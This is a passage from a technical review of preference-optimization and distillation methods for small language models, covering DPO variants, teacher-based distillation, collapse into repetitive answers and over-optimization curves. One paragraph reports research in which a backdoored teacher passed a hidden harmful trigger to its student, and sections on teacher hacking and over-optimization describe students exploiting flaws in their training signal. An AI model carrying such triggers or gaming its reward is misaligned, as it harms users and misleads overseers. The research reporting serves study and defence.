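Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the KL penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent a larger fall. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. Let t be the student's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. The answer's contribution to the penalty is proportional to t × log t, so making the answer less likely reduces the penalty from 0 when t is 1 to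 a minimum of −0.37 when t is 0.37. In the full KL divergence, the answers that gain probability offset this reduction, but here answers outside the dataset can gain probability without a penalty.

If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as the rewards of the answers in it, the best student under this second objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability. DPO won't necessarily produce such a student, since its loss is compatible with both objectives.

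Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. GPT-4 preferred the student to the original model 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This doesn't prove that the falling likelihoods caused the decline, because longer training changes much else.

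A short trial might not show displacement that would appear in a full run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

### Protecting the chosen answer

Several methods make the loss depend on the chosen answer's probability as well as on the margin. In the table, C is the implicit reward of the chosen answer and R that of the rejected one.

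| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigmoid(C − R) |
| DPO with an SFT term | −log sigmoid(C − R) − alpha × log P(chosen) |
| DPO-Positive | −log sigmoid(C − R − lambda × max(0, −C)) |
| APO-zero | −sigmoid(C) + sigmoid(R) |
| APO-down | sigmoid(C) − sigmoid(C − R) |

The SFT term trains the student to make the chosen answer more likely, and alpha sets its weight. Cho and colleagues point out that a suitable alpha is hard to find. With beta at 0.1, DPO's gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability has a weight of 0.05 at the start, so an SFT term with alpha at 1 is 20 times as strong. By the time the margin is 3, it is over 200 times as strong, and training is mostly SFT. In their analysis of a single pair, an alpha of 0.1 or less hardly changed DPO's behaviour, while an alpha of 10 moved the student far from the reference model. The effect of a given alpha also depends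 on whether the developer sums or averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens.

Even if the SFT term works as intended, it protects only the kind of answer that appears in the pairs. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used a version that averages over tokens to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to work with financial filings. The chosen answers' probability stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy barely changed on extracting details from a filing, but it fell by 30 percentage points on a task that required choosing one of five labels.

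None of Yuan's pairs covered the labelling task, and in most of them the chosen answer was a long analysis. Yuan did not include a run without the SFT term, so the damage could have come from lowering the probability of the rejected answers or from extra training on long answers.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was at the start. In the worked example with log-ratios of −10 and −40, C is −1 and R is −4. With lambda at 5, the penalty turns the margin of 3 into −2 and raises the loss from 0.049 to 2.13. For log-ratios of +2 and −3, the loss stays at 0.474. Cho and colleagues object that once the chosen answer is back at its original probability, the method is the same as DPO, and the student can again reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer alone. In their toy experiment, the chosen answer sometimes stayed almost exactly where it had started.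 (In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), DPOP, the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive, refers to a different method, which penalises an extra answer that a model generates.)

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the student can gain from making the rejected answer less likely. It replaces the student's probability of that answer with the average of the student's and the reference model's probabilities. This average can't fall below half of the reference probability, so with beta at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's probability can add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from making the chosen answer more likely.

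The comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest students in this literature. The first column of scores is for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the second is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The students were trained on different data for each benchmark.

| Method | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 26.9 |
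| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 30.0 |

Cho and colleagues ran each setting once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so scores in this range have a standard error of nearly 2 points, about the size of the largest difference in the IFEval column. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO-Positive scored slightly lower than DPO on IFEval. The results don't establish a ranking, but they show no sign of harm from protecting the chosen answer.

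### Anchored preference optimization

Raising the probability of the chosen answer is a mistake if the student already writes better ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents two versions of APO, the method that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits a student that writes worse answers than the chosen ones. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and suits a student that already writes better answers.

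APO-zero also treats the two answers separately. When C is −1 and R is −4, DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with the same small weight, 0.047 times beta. APO-zero's weights are 0.197 for the chosen answer and 0.018 for the rejected one, also times beta, so nearly all of its push goes to raising the chosen answer. That push fades as C becomes very negative, so a chosen answer whose log-ratio has reached −100 gets almost no help.

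D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, for the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Source of pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from UltraFeedback's models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
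| Two answers from the student, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the student's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the student's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. APO-down worked best on UltraFeedback, where about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than the student. APO-zero had a large advantage on the revisions, which improved on the student's answers. But on a later version of the test, training on the revisions gained 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO, so the advantage may be much smaller than the table shows. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates every method's score.

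In the last row, the chosen answers came from a much stronger model, but APO-zero made the student worse, while SFT improved it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that independently written answers differ in too many irrelevant ways, and that contrastive training learns from all of them. A revision keeps most of the original text, so more of the differences are improvements. This is another reason to try SFT on a strong teacher's answers before pairing them with the student's own.

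The success of the revisions can be compatible with the finding that similar answers cause displacement, although the two seem to conflict. Answers can share wording without producing similar internal states in the model, and APO-zero explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer.

### KTO, ORPO and whether the choice of loss matters

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains on single answers labelled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up, so it doesn't need pairs. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain, training pushes the implicit reward of good answers above a threshold and that of bad answers below it. The threshold is beta times the KL divergence between the student and the reference model. Since it is never negative, KTO pushes good answers to become more likely than they were, which DPO doesn't do. This helps if the good answers are better than the student's own,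 but it can harm a strong student.

Hong and colleagues introduced ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage and has no reference model. It adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two answers, where an answer with probability p has odds p / (1 − p). *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) writes the core of ORPO as the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's odds to the rejected answer's. Omitting the reference model saves memory but removes the restraint on how far the student can move from its starting point.

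Changing the loss probably matters less than the number of published variants suggests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 of them with plain DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter student, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO came closest, averaging 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. That difference is large, and five seeds may have been too few to confirm it. KTO, ORPO and two other variants also failed to beat DPO consistently on two product-review writing tasks in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026).

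Plain DPO is therefore a reasonable first choice for most small students, provided that the developer records the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. If the chosen answers become much less likely, the developer can sample a few dozen new answers to see what the student produces instead. If those are worse, a sensible first remedy is to remove the pairs with the most similar answers. In the refusal experiments, this worked better than adding an SFT term.

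## Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its verdicts

A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. A teacher with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 30 million probabilities when it reads a 300-token answer, and the verdict leaves out nearly all the information in them. A developer with access to these probabilities can use them to train the student on how much better one answer is, or on which words make an answer worse.

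### Scoring every token with two teachers

DPO seems to do little for very small students. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, found that it raised the MT-Bench score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.34 points and that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by 0.07, and lowered that of a 500-million-parameter model by 0.02. Their alternative, advantage-guided distillation (ADPA), uses two versions of one larger model. The reference teacher has had only SFT, while the aligned teacher has had DPO as well. Comparing the two shows which tokens DPO made more likely:

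advantage = beta × log(aligned teacher's probability / reference teacher's probability)

Before training, the student writes an answer to each prompt and both teachers read it. The loss then rewards the student, at every position in that answer, for putting probability on tokens with a high advantage:

SFT loss on the chosen answer − gamma × sum of P(token) × log(aligned / reference)

The sum runs over all positions and all candidate tokens, and P is the student's probability. Suppose an answer about freezing rice begins "Yes, but" and only three tokens could come next. The last column shows how one step of size 1 changes the student's token scores, leaving out the SFT term.

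| Next token | Reference teacher | Aligned teacher | Log of the ratio | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cool" | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| "only" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "why" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The student learns about all three tokens, although its answer contained only one of them. To test whether this helps, Gao, Wan and colleagues also used the two teachers' probabilities to train two students with reinforcement learning. One received a reward for each token it wrote, and the other received a single reward for the whole answer. The student rewarded for each token won 40.0% of comparisons against ADPA's answers, and the student rewarded for the whole answer won 27.7%. Both differed from ADPA in the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so the amount of information may not explain the whole difference.

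Nothing in the advantage term keeps the student close to either teacher. The student does best on this term by putting all its probability on the token with the largest ratio, even if both teachers give that token a low probability. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a log-ratio of 2.3, over three times that of "cool". Only the SFT term limits this, so the value of gamma matters. In tests on the 1.8-billion-parameter student, scores from a reward model improved as gamma rose to 3 and declined above that.

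It isn't clear that training on the advantage works better than simply imitating the aligned teacher. The same researchers also trained students to match that teacher's probabilities on both answers of each pair, a method they call DCKD. On MT-Bench, ADPA scored higher than DCKD with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student (3.88 against 3.50), but lower with the 500-million-parameter student (2.56 against 2.67) and with Llama 2 7B (4.53 against 4.96). Running DCKD first and ADPA afterwards worked best for all three students.

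### Matching a distribution over rankings

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares whole answers but replaces the single winner with a probability for every possible ranking. In its method, preference-aligned distillation (PAD), the student writes four answers to a prompt. The teacher and the student each score every answer, and training brings the rankings implied by the student's scores into line with those implied by the teacher's.

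A model's basic score for an answer is its average log-probability per token. If w is exp(beta × score), the probability of ranking three answers in the order A, B, C is

w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability to each possible ranking of three or more answers. If the teacher's weights for answers A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The order B, A, C has 0.26, and C, B, A has only 0.03. A student with equal weights gives each of the six orders 0.17, so a training step makes A more likely and C less likely. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, which is zero when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. Training therefore doesn't push the student to become more certain than the teacher, whereas DPO keeps rewarding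 a wider margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

Log-probability is a poor measure of quality, though. A model may rate "pros and cons" above "cons and pros" just because people write it more often. Gu and colleagues therefore also show the teacher the four answers as options in a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives each option's letter. The log of that probability makes up 80% of the teacher's final score.

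PAD depends on this correction. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for answer length, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 43.8% with DPO, 41.6% with uncorrected PAD and 49.6% with the full method. Training on only the teacher's most likely ranking, with the correction, gave 46.1%. So the teacher's probabilities for its judgements were the most useful, and its probabilities for the text of the answers added little. Gu and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce computation by dropping the log-probabilities and using only the multiple-choice question.

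### Replacing the label with a reward score

Reward model distillation takes its extra information from a reward model, which can be of any size. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, score every answer in the dataset once, before training. The loss for a pair is

(m − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))²

where m is DPO's reward margin. If the two rice answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the target margin is 1. At the start m is 0, so a training step widens it. The push stops when m reaches 1, and if m overshoots to 1.5, the loss pulls it back. The penalty in ML-RDPO has the same form, with a teacher's ratings as the target.

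DPO has no such stopping point, as the toy case with three answers showed. Fisch and colleagues prove the same for whole datasets in which no answer is both chosen and rejected, using a simplified model with a separate parameter for every answer. Changing beta doesn't help, since it affects only how fast the rejected answers' probabilities fall towards zero.

A reward model can be wrong too, so they also propose optimising for the worst case across a family of plausible reward models, which amounts to adding a KL penalty. Their methods performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when the data were biased.

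### Adding the teacher's value to DPO

In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) keep the preference labels and add a term from a teacher that has been through DPO. Their method, TVKD, uses the teacher's raw token scores, before the softmax. At each point in an answer, the teacher's value is

V = beta × log(sum over tokens of exp(raw score / beta))

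V is high when many next tokens have high scores. Each token earns a shaping reward, which is V after the token minus V before it. Over a whole answer these differences add up to V at the end minus V at the start. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so the starting values cancel, and the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(m − alpha × (V at the end of chosen − V at the end of rejected))

Here m is beta times the difference between the student's log-probabilities for the two answers, with no reference model, and alpha sets the teacher's influence. Although the derivation goes token by token, the teacher contributes one number per pair, much as the rating gap does in RDPO. If the student finds the two answers equally likely, a teacher's term of 1 raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31 and makes the training step about 1.5 times as large. A term of −1 makes the step about half as large. In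 both cases the step favours the chosen answer.

Kwon and colleagues cite a well-known theorem to argue that shaping cannot change which student is best. For tasks that end, however, the theorem requires the value to be the same at every endpoint. If it were the same, the teacher's term would vanish from the loss and the method would do nothing.

It is also unclear whether V measures quality. Adding 5 to every raw score at one position raises V by 5 but doesn't change the teacher's probabilities. In the researchers' test, the shaping term identified the preferred answer in only 25.8% of pairs, when guessing should give about 50%. They count this as a success because using log-probabilities identified it in only 19.6%. TVKD improved most students a little, but possibly not for the reason given in its derivation.

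### How much the students gained

The table compares each method with DPO in its own paper's experiments. The Open LLM Leaderboard is a set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

| Method | Student | Test | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADPA | Llama 3.2 1B | MT-Bench | 3.40 | 3.88 |
| ADPA | Llama 3.2 1B | Open LLM Leaderboard | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| PAD | Gemma 2 2B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 43.8 | 49.6 |
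| PAD | Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| PAD | Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| PAD | Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| TVKD | Danube3 500M | MT-Bench | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| TVKD | Llama 3.2 1B | MT-Bench | 3.70 | 3.97 |
| TVKD | Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 5.08 | 5.19 |

Several of these gains are no more than a point on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of a point on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The gains don't carry over well between laboratories either. Kwon and colleagues reran ADPA with the same student, teacher and two preference datasets, but with a different GPT model as the grader. ADPA beat DPO by 0.03 on one dataset (3.73 to 3.70) and lost by 0.20 on the other (3.57 to 3.77). In the original experiments it had won by 0.48 and 0.24. Both groups also tested a version of reward model distillation on this 1-billion-parameter student, and it scored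 below DPO in all four comparisons.

The choice of teacher can matter far more than the choice of method. Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student with plain DPO, and its adjusted win rate rose from 31.4% to 49.4% when they replaced an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. Using PAD instead of plain DPO added 2.2 points with the Llama teacher and 2.5 with the Gemma teacher.

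*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that runs DPO on only 40% of the tokens, chosen by comparing the student's probabilities with another model's. A 0.5-billion-parameter student trained with standard DPO won 13.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. With the new method, it won 14.5% when the other model was its own size and 22.5% when the other model had 10 billion parameters. Dong doesn't name the models, so the result is hard for others to check.

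### What the teacher has to provide

ADPA has the strictest requirements. The developer needs two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after, which usually means running DPO on a large open model. Both versions' token probabilities must cover the same tokens as the student's, so all three models need the same vocabulary. PAD and reward model distillation compare scores for whole answers, so the vocabularies can differ. Gu and colleagues used their Gemma teacher with Llama and Qwen students.

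PAD won't work with a commercial service that returns only text. TVKD needs the raw scores, so even a service that returns probabilities isn't enough. In practice, most of these methods require an open teacher that the developer can run. With a closed one, DPO on its verdicts or SFT on its answers may be the only options.

A developer can keep storage manageable by saving only the largest probabilities. Gao, Wan and colleagues stored 50 per position. For 60,000 answers of 300 tokens, that is 900 million entries, or about 5 gigabytes, while storing a full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take over 4 terabytes. But this method omits any token that fell out of the aligned teacher's top 50, so the student learns nothing about the tokens that DPO suppressed most strongly.

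PAD's largest use of compute is generating and scoring several answers per prompt. Increasing the number of answers from four to twelve raised training time from 12 to 42 GPU hours and the Gemma student's adjusted win rate from 49.4% to 52.7%.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation does without preference pairs. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives a probability for each token, based on the student's text up to that point. In the common version, the update for each token is proportional to

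a = log T(token) − log P(token)

where T is the teacher's probability and P the student's. If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, a is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, a is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, this reduces KL(student ‖ teacher). The student picks up the teacher's preferences only so far as they show in its probabilities, along with everything else that does.

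The method has become a standard part of training large open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For small chat students, it hasn't clearly beaten training on preference pairs. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma student scored 43.0% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with MiniLLM, an early version of the method, and 43.8% when trained with DPO.

On-policy distillation also takes a lot of compute, because the student has to keep writing new answers and the teacher has to read them all. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute, in which a fixed copy of the student writes all the answers once and the developer stores the teacher's probabilities. According to the paper, reusing the same probabilities makes the teacher's mistakes matter more. Developers may also need to choose the teacher before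 SFT. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student was first trained with SFT on answers from the same teacher that would later score it, following a rule from earlier work.

### Teacher hacking

Matching the teacher more closely doesn't always make the student better. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin et al., 2025) studies teacher hacking, a form of over-optimisation in which the student exploits the teacher's imperfections. This is usually hard to measure because nobody has a perfect model to compare the student with. In the paper's experiments, an oracle model defines the correct distribution of answers, the teacher learns from the oracle, and the student learns only from the teacher. The researchers can then measure the student's distance from both the oracle and the teacher.

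When the student trained on a fixed dataset, teacher hacking occurred, and getting closer to the teacher no longer meant getting closer to the oracle. Generating fresh data during training largely prevented this, and the researchers identify the diversity of the data as the key factor. They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. In healthy training, the student's distance from the teacher falls as a power of the number of steps, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. When hacking occurred, the distance departed from that line.

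Fresh data can't give the student knowledge that the teacher lacks. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyse small mathematical networks, not language models, in a setting where the true function depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. They prove that strengthening this factor increases the student's true error but doesn't affect how well the student imitates the teacher, because the factor never enters the training signal. A developer therefore can't detect this kind of fault from the distillation loss, and can find it only by testing the student on the task itself.

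Close imitation can also pass on behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a teacher to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger. The student learned the same behaviour, while getting better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The transfer required both a sabotaged teacher and training prompts that contained the trigger.

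### Why some students collapse

Two 2026 studies of mathematical reasoning examine a more obvious failure, in which the student's answers become endless and repetitive. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, the student had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its teacher was a version of the student that had undergone further reinforcement learning. In the failed run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained.

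| Measure on AIME problems, 2024 to 2026 | Successful student | Failed student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy after training | 37.1% | 5.4% |
| Answers that reached the length limit, after training | 16.5% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive answers, after training | 0% | 38.0% |

Only 2.1% of the 4-billion-parameter teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The training loss converged smoothly in both runs, so it did not show the problem.

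The cause was visible before training began. Cui, Yan and colleagues took answers from each untrained student and sorted them into ten groups by their average value of a. In the successful pairing, the answers that the teacher scored highest were shorter and more often correct. In the failed pairing, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct, since the student started with an accuracy of 0.2%. Larger Qwen3 teachers showed a similar pattern, so a stronger teacher didn't solve the problem.

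Even the successful student seems to have become more reliable without learning to solve new problems. Its advantage over the version before training shrank as both got more attempts per problem. After the researchers sampled more answers and checked them by hand, they found no problem that only the trained version could solve.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain how repetition can earn a high score. The teacher predicts each token from what the student has already written. If the student has repeated a sentence many times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, and both models give it a high probability. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. When the teacher continued from the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

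If divergence averages 0.2 per token in ordinary text and a sixty-third of that in repeated text, an answer with 100 ordinary tokens followed by 900 tokens of one repeated sentence averages about 0.023. That is almost nine times lower than the average for a student that kept working on the problem, so by this measure the looping student agrees better with the teacher. Training then favours the loops. When most values of a are negative, updates mainly make tokens less likely, and tokens inside a loop lose the least because their values are near zero.

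In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

### Preventing the collapse

Cui, Yan and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to ignore every answer that reached the length limit. This left only about 10% of the answers for training, but average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, and by only 0.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The second was to start with a version of the student that had already been through SFT. That student rarely wrote loops to begin with, never collapsed and reached 16.4%, although its starting accuracy was also higher.

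Yu and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, TIDE, ignores positions where the models already agree and corrects the worst disagreements in two ways:

- When the student has written a token that the teacher considers almost impossible, a can be hugely negative. In ordinary training, the most extreme 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the total update. TIDE replaces a with 2 × (exp(a/2) − 1), which turns −1 into −0.79 and −10 into −1.99, and never goes below −2.
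- When the teacher favours a token that the student almost never writes, ordinary training has nothing to reinforce. TIDE trains the student directly on the probabilities of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, ordinary on-policy distillation left average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks at its starting level of 6.9%, while TIDE raised it to 20.3%. Average answer length fell from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. Reinforcement learning on correct answers, without a teacher, reached 16.3%. With the successful teacher-student pairing from the other study, TIDE scored only one point higher than ordinary distillation (46.7% versus 45.7%).

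Both studies observed the collapse in the same student, a pretrained model that had never been through SFT, so the collapse may be much less common in students that have. SFT might also achieve much of what TIDE does. On the three tests both studies used, the student with prior SFT scored 38.9%, 9.2% and 10.0%, and the TIDE student scored 39.4%, 10.0% and 4.6%, though their teachers and training data differed.

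A developer can check for the problem before training by having the student write a few hundred answers and reading the ones with the highest average score from the teacher. If those are long and repetitive, the student probably needs SFT first.

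## How far to train before quality falls

Preference training usually improves a student at first and makes it worse if it goes on too long. The training loss keeps falling before and after the turning point, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. Researchers have traced this rise and fall in quality, first with a separate reward model and then with DPO.

### A formula for the rise and fall

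Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed to measure true quality many thousands of times, which was impractical with human raters, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.2-billion-parameter student to score well on a proxy, and recorded its gold score during training.

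The gold score rose, levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting point. The average gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and have nothing to do with DPO's beta. The slope of this curve is a − b − b × log d, which is zero when log d equals a/b − 1. Quality therefore peaks at

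d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the score there is b × d. The student is back where it started when log d equals a/b. That is e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL divergence. (The formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

The table shows two curves with invented constants. Both have a at 1.

| KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.5 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
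| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak. With b at 0.5, the score stays within 10% of its best value between a divergence of 4 and 16, so a developer doesn't need to stop at exactly the right step. But a small change in b moves the peak a long way. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for every proxy, and b shrank as the proxies got larger. With a better reward model, the student could therefore train further before its quality fell, but it improved at about the same rate at first.

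Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the student writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only when they are averaged over many questions.

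They attribute the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Random noise in its scores makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under their assumptions noise alone can't make quality fall. Quality can fall only if the student produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as far longer ones.

They also varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gold score depended only on how far the student had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

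The gold model is only a model of human preferences, so a student could get a perfect score from it and still disappoint people in ways the experiment could not measure.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO is safer because it has no separate reward model to exploit, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia students of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with SFT and then for one epoch, or full pass, on 92,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of beta with each of three losses: DPO, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC. The SLiC loss for a pair is 1 − m until the reward margin m reaches 1, and zero after that. GPT-4 Turbo compared each student's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

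With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the student's KL divergence from its reference model increased. The 1-billion-parameter student diverged the most and had the lowest win rates, which began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter student's win rates fell less, and with IPO they hardly fell at all.

When beta was low, most runs of the largest student peaked after about a quarter of the epoch. That is only about 180 updates at 128 pairs per batch, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The researchers saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may have come earlier or later. A win rate measured on 256 prompts also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But the pattern appeared across many runs, and again with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of conversations.

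The formula from the reward-model experiments fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the claim that win rates rise and then fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

The usual training statistics did not help find the peak. Under DPO and SLiC, a student's win rate had almost no relation to its loss or to its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranked correctly by its implicit rewards. Under IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together, but only because larger students did better on both. Among students of the same size, the relation disappeared.

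I think the effect of student size is compatible with the earlier experiments, even though students of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence in those. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model the same when they enlarged the student. In DPO, the student's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a smaller student also has a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models had larger values of b. Small students also rely more on length as a shortcut. However, all three sizes used the same learning rate, so the 1-billion-parameter student might have trained longer before its quality fell if the rate had been lower.

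### What the pairs leave open

The toy case with three answers showed that DPO leaves answers outside the data unconstrained. The 92,000 pairs in the Reddit dataset constrain at most 92,000 differences between answers, a tiny fraction of the differences between possible summaries.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example in which answer 1 beats answer 2 in one verdict and loses to it in another. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor. If the two answers started out equally likely, a student can reach this minimum by giving each a probability of 0.5, or by keeping them equal but giving almost all the probability to a third answer that appears in neither verdict.

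They also trained a small recurrent network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time. They used SFT on three of the possible sequences, then preference training on a single pair. All three losses moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the pair, and which sequences gained under DPO varied from run to run. Likelihood displacement can therefore cause the damage even without a flawed reward model, since nothing in the data ensures that the answers gaining probability are good.

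DPO also restrains the student less as it moves away from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that near the start of training, the DPO loss is roughly a linear term that favours a wider margin plus a term proportional to the margin squared. If the student itself had written the answers, reducing the squared term would have the same effect as reducing the KL divergence. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the student still resembles the model that wrote the answers.

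### Aiming for a fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They motivate it with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which an answer with a reward 2.3 higher than another's wins 91% of the time, and one with a reward 4.6 higher wins 99%. If an answer always wins, the difference has to be infinite, and an infinite reward outweighs any penalty. Preference data often looks this certain because most pairs have only one verdict. Training a separate reward model provides some protection, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), but DPO loses it because it doesn't train one.

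IPO therefore maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, in place of the reward. Let h be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that DPO's margin m is beta × h. The IPO loss for a pair is

(h − 1 / (2 × beta))²

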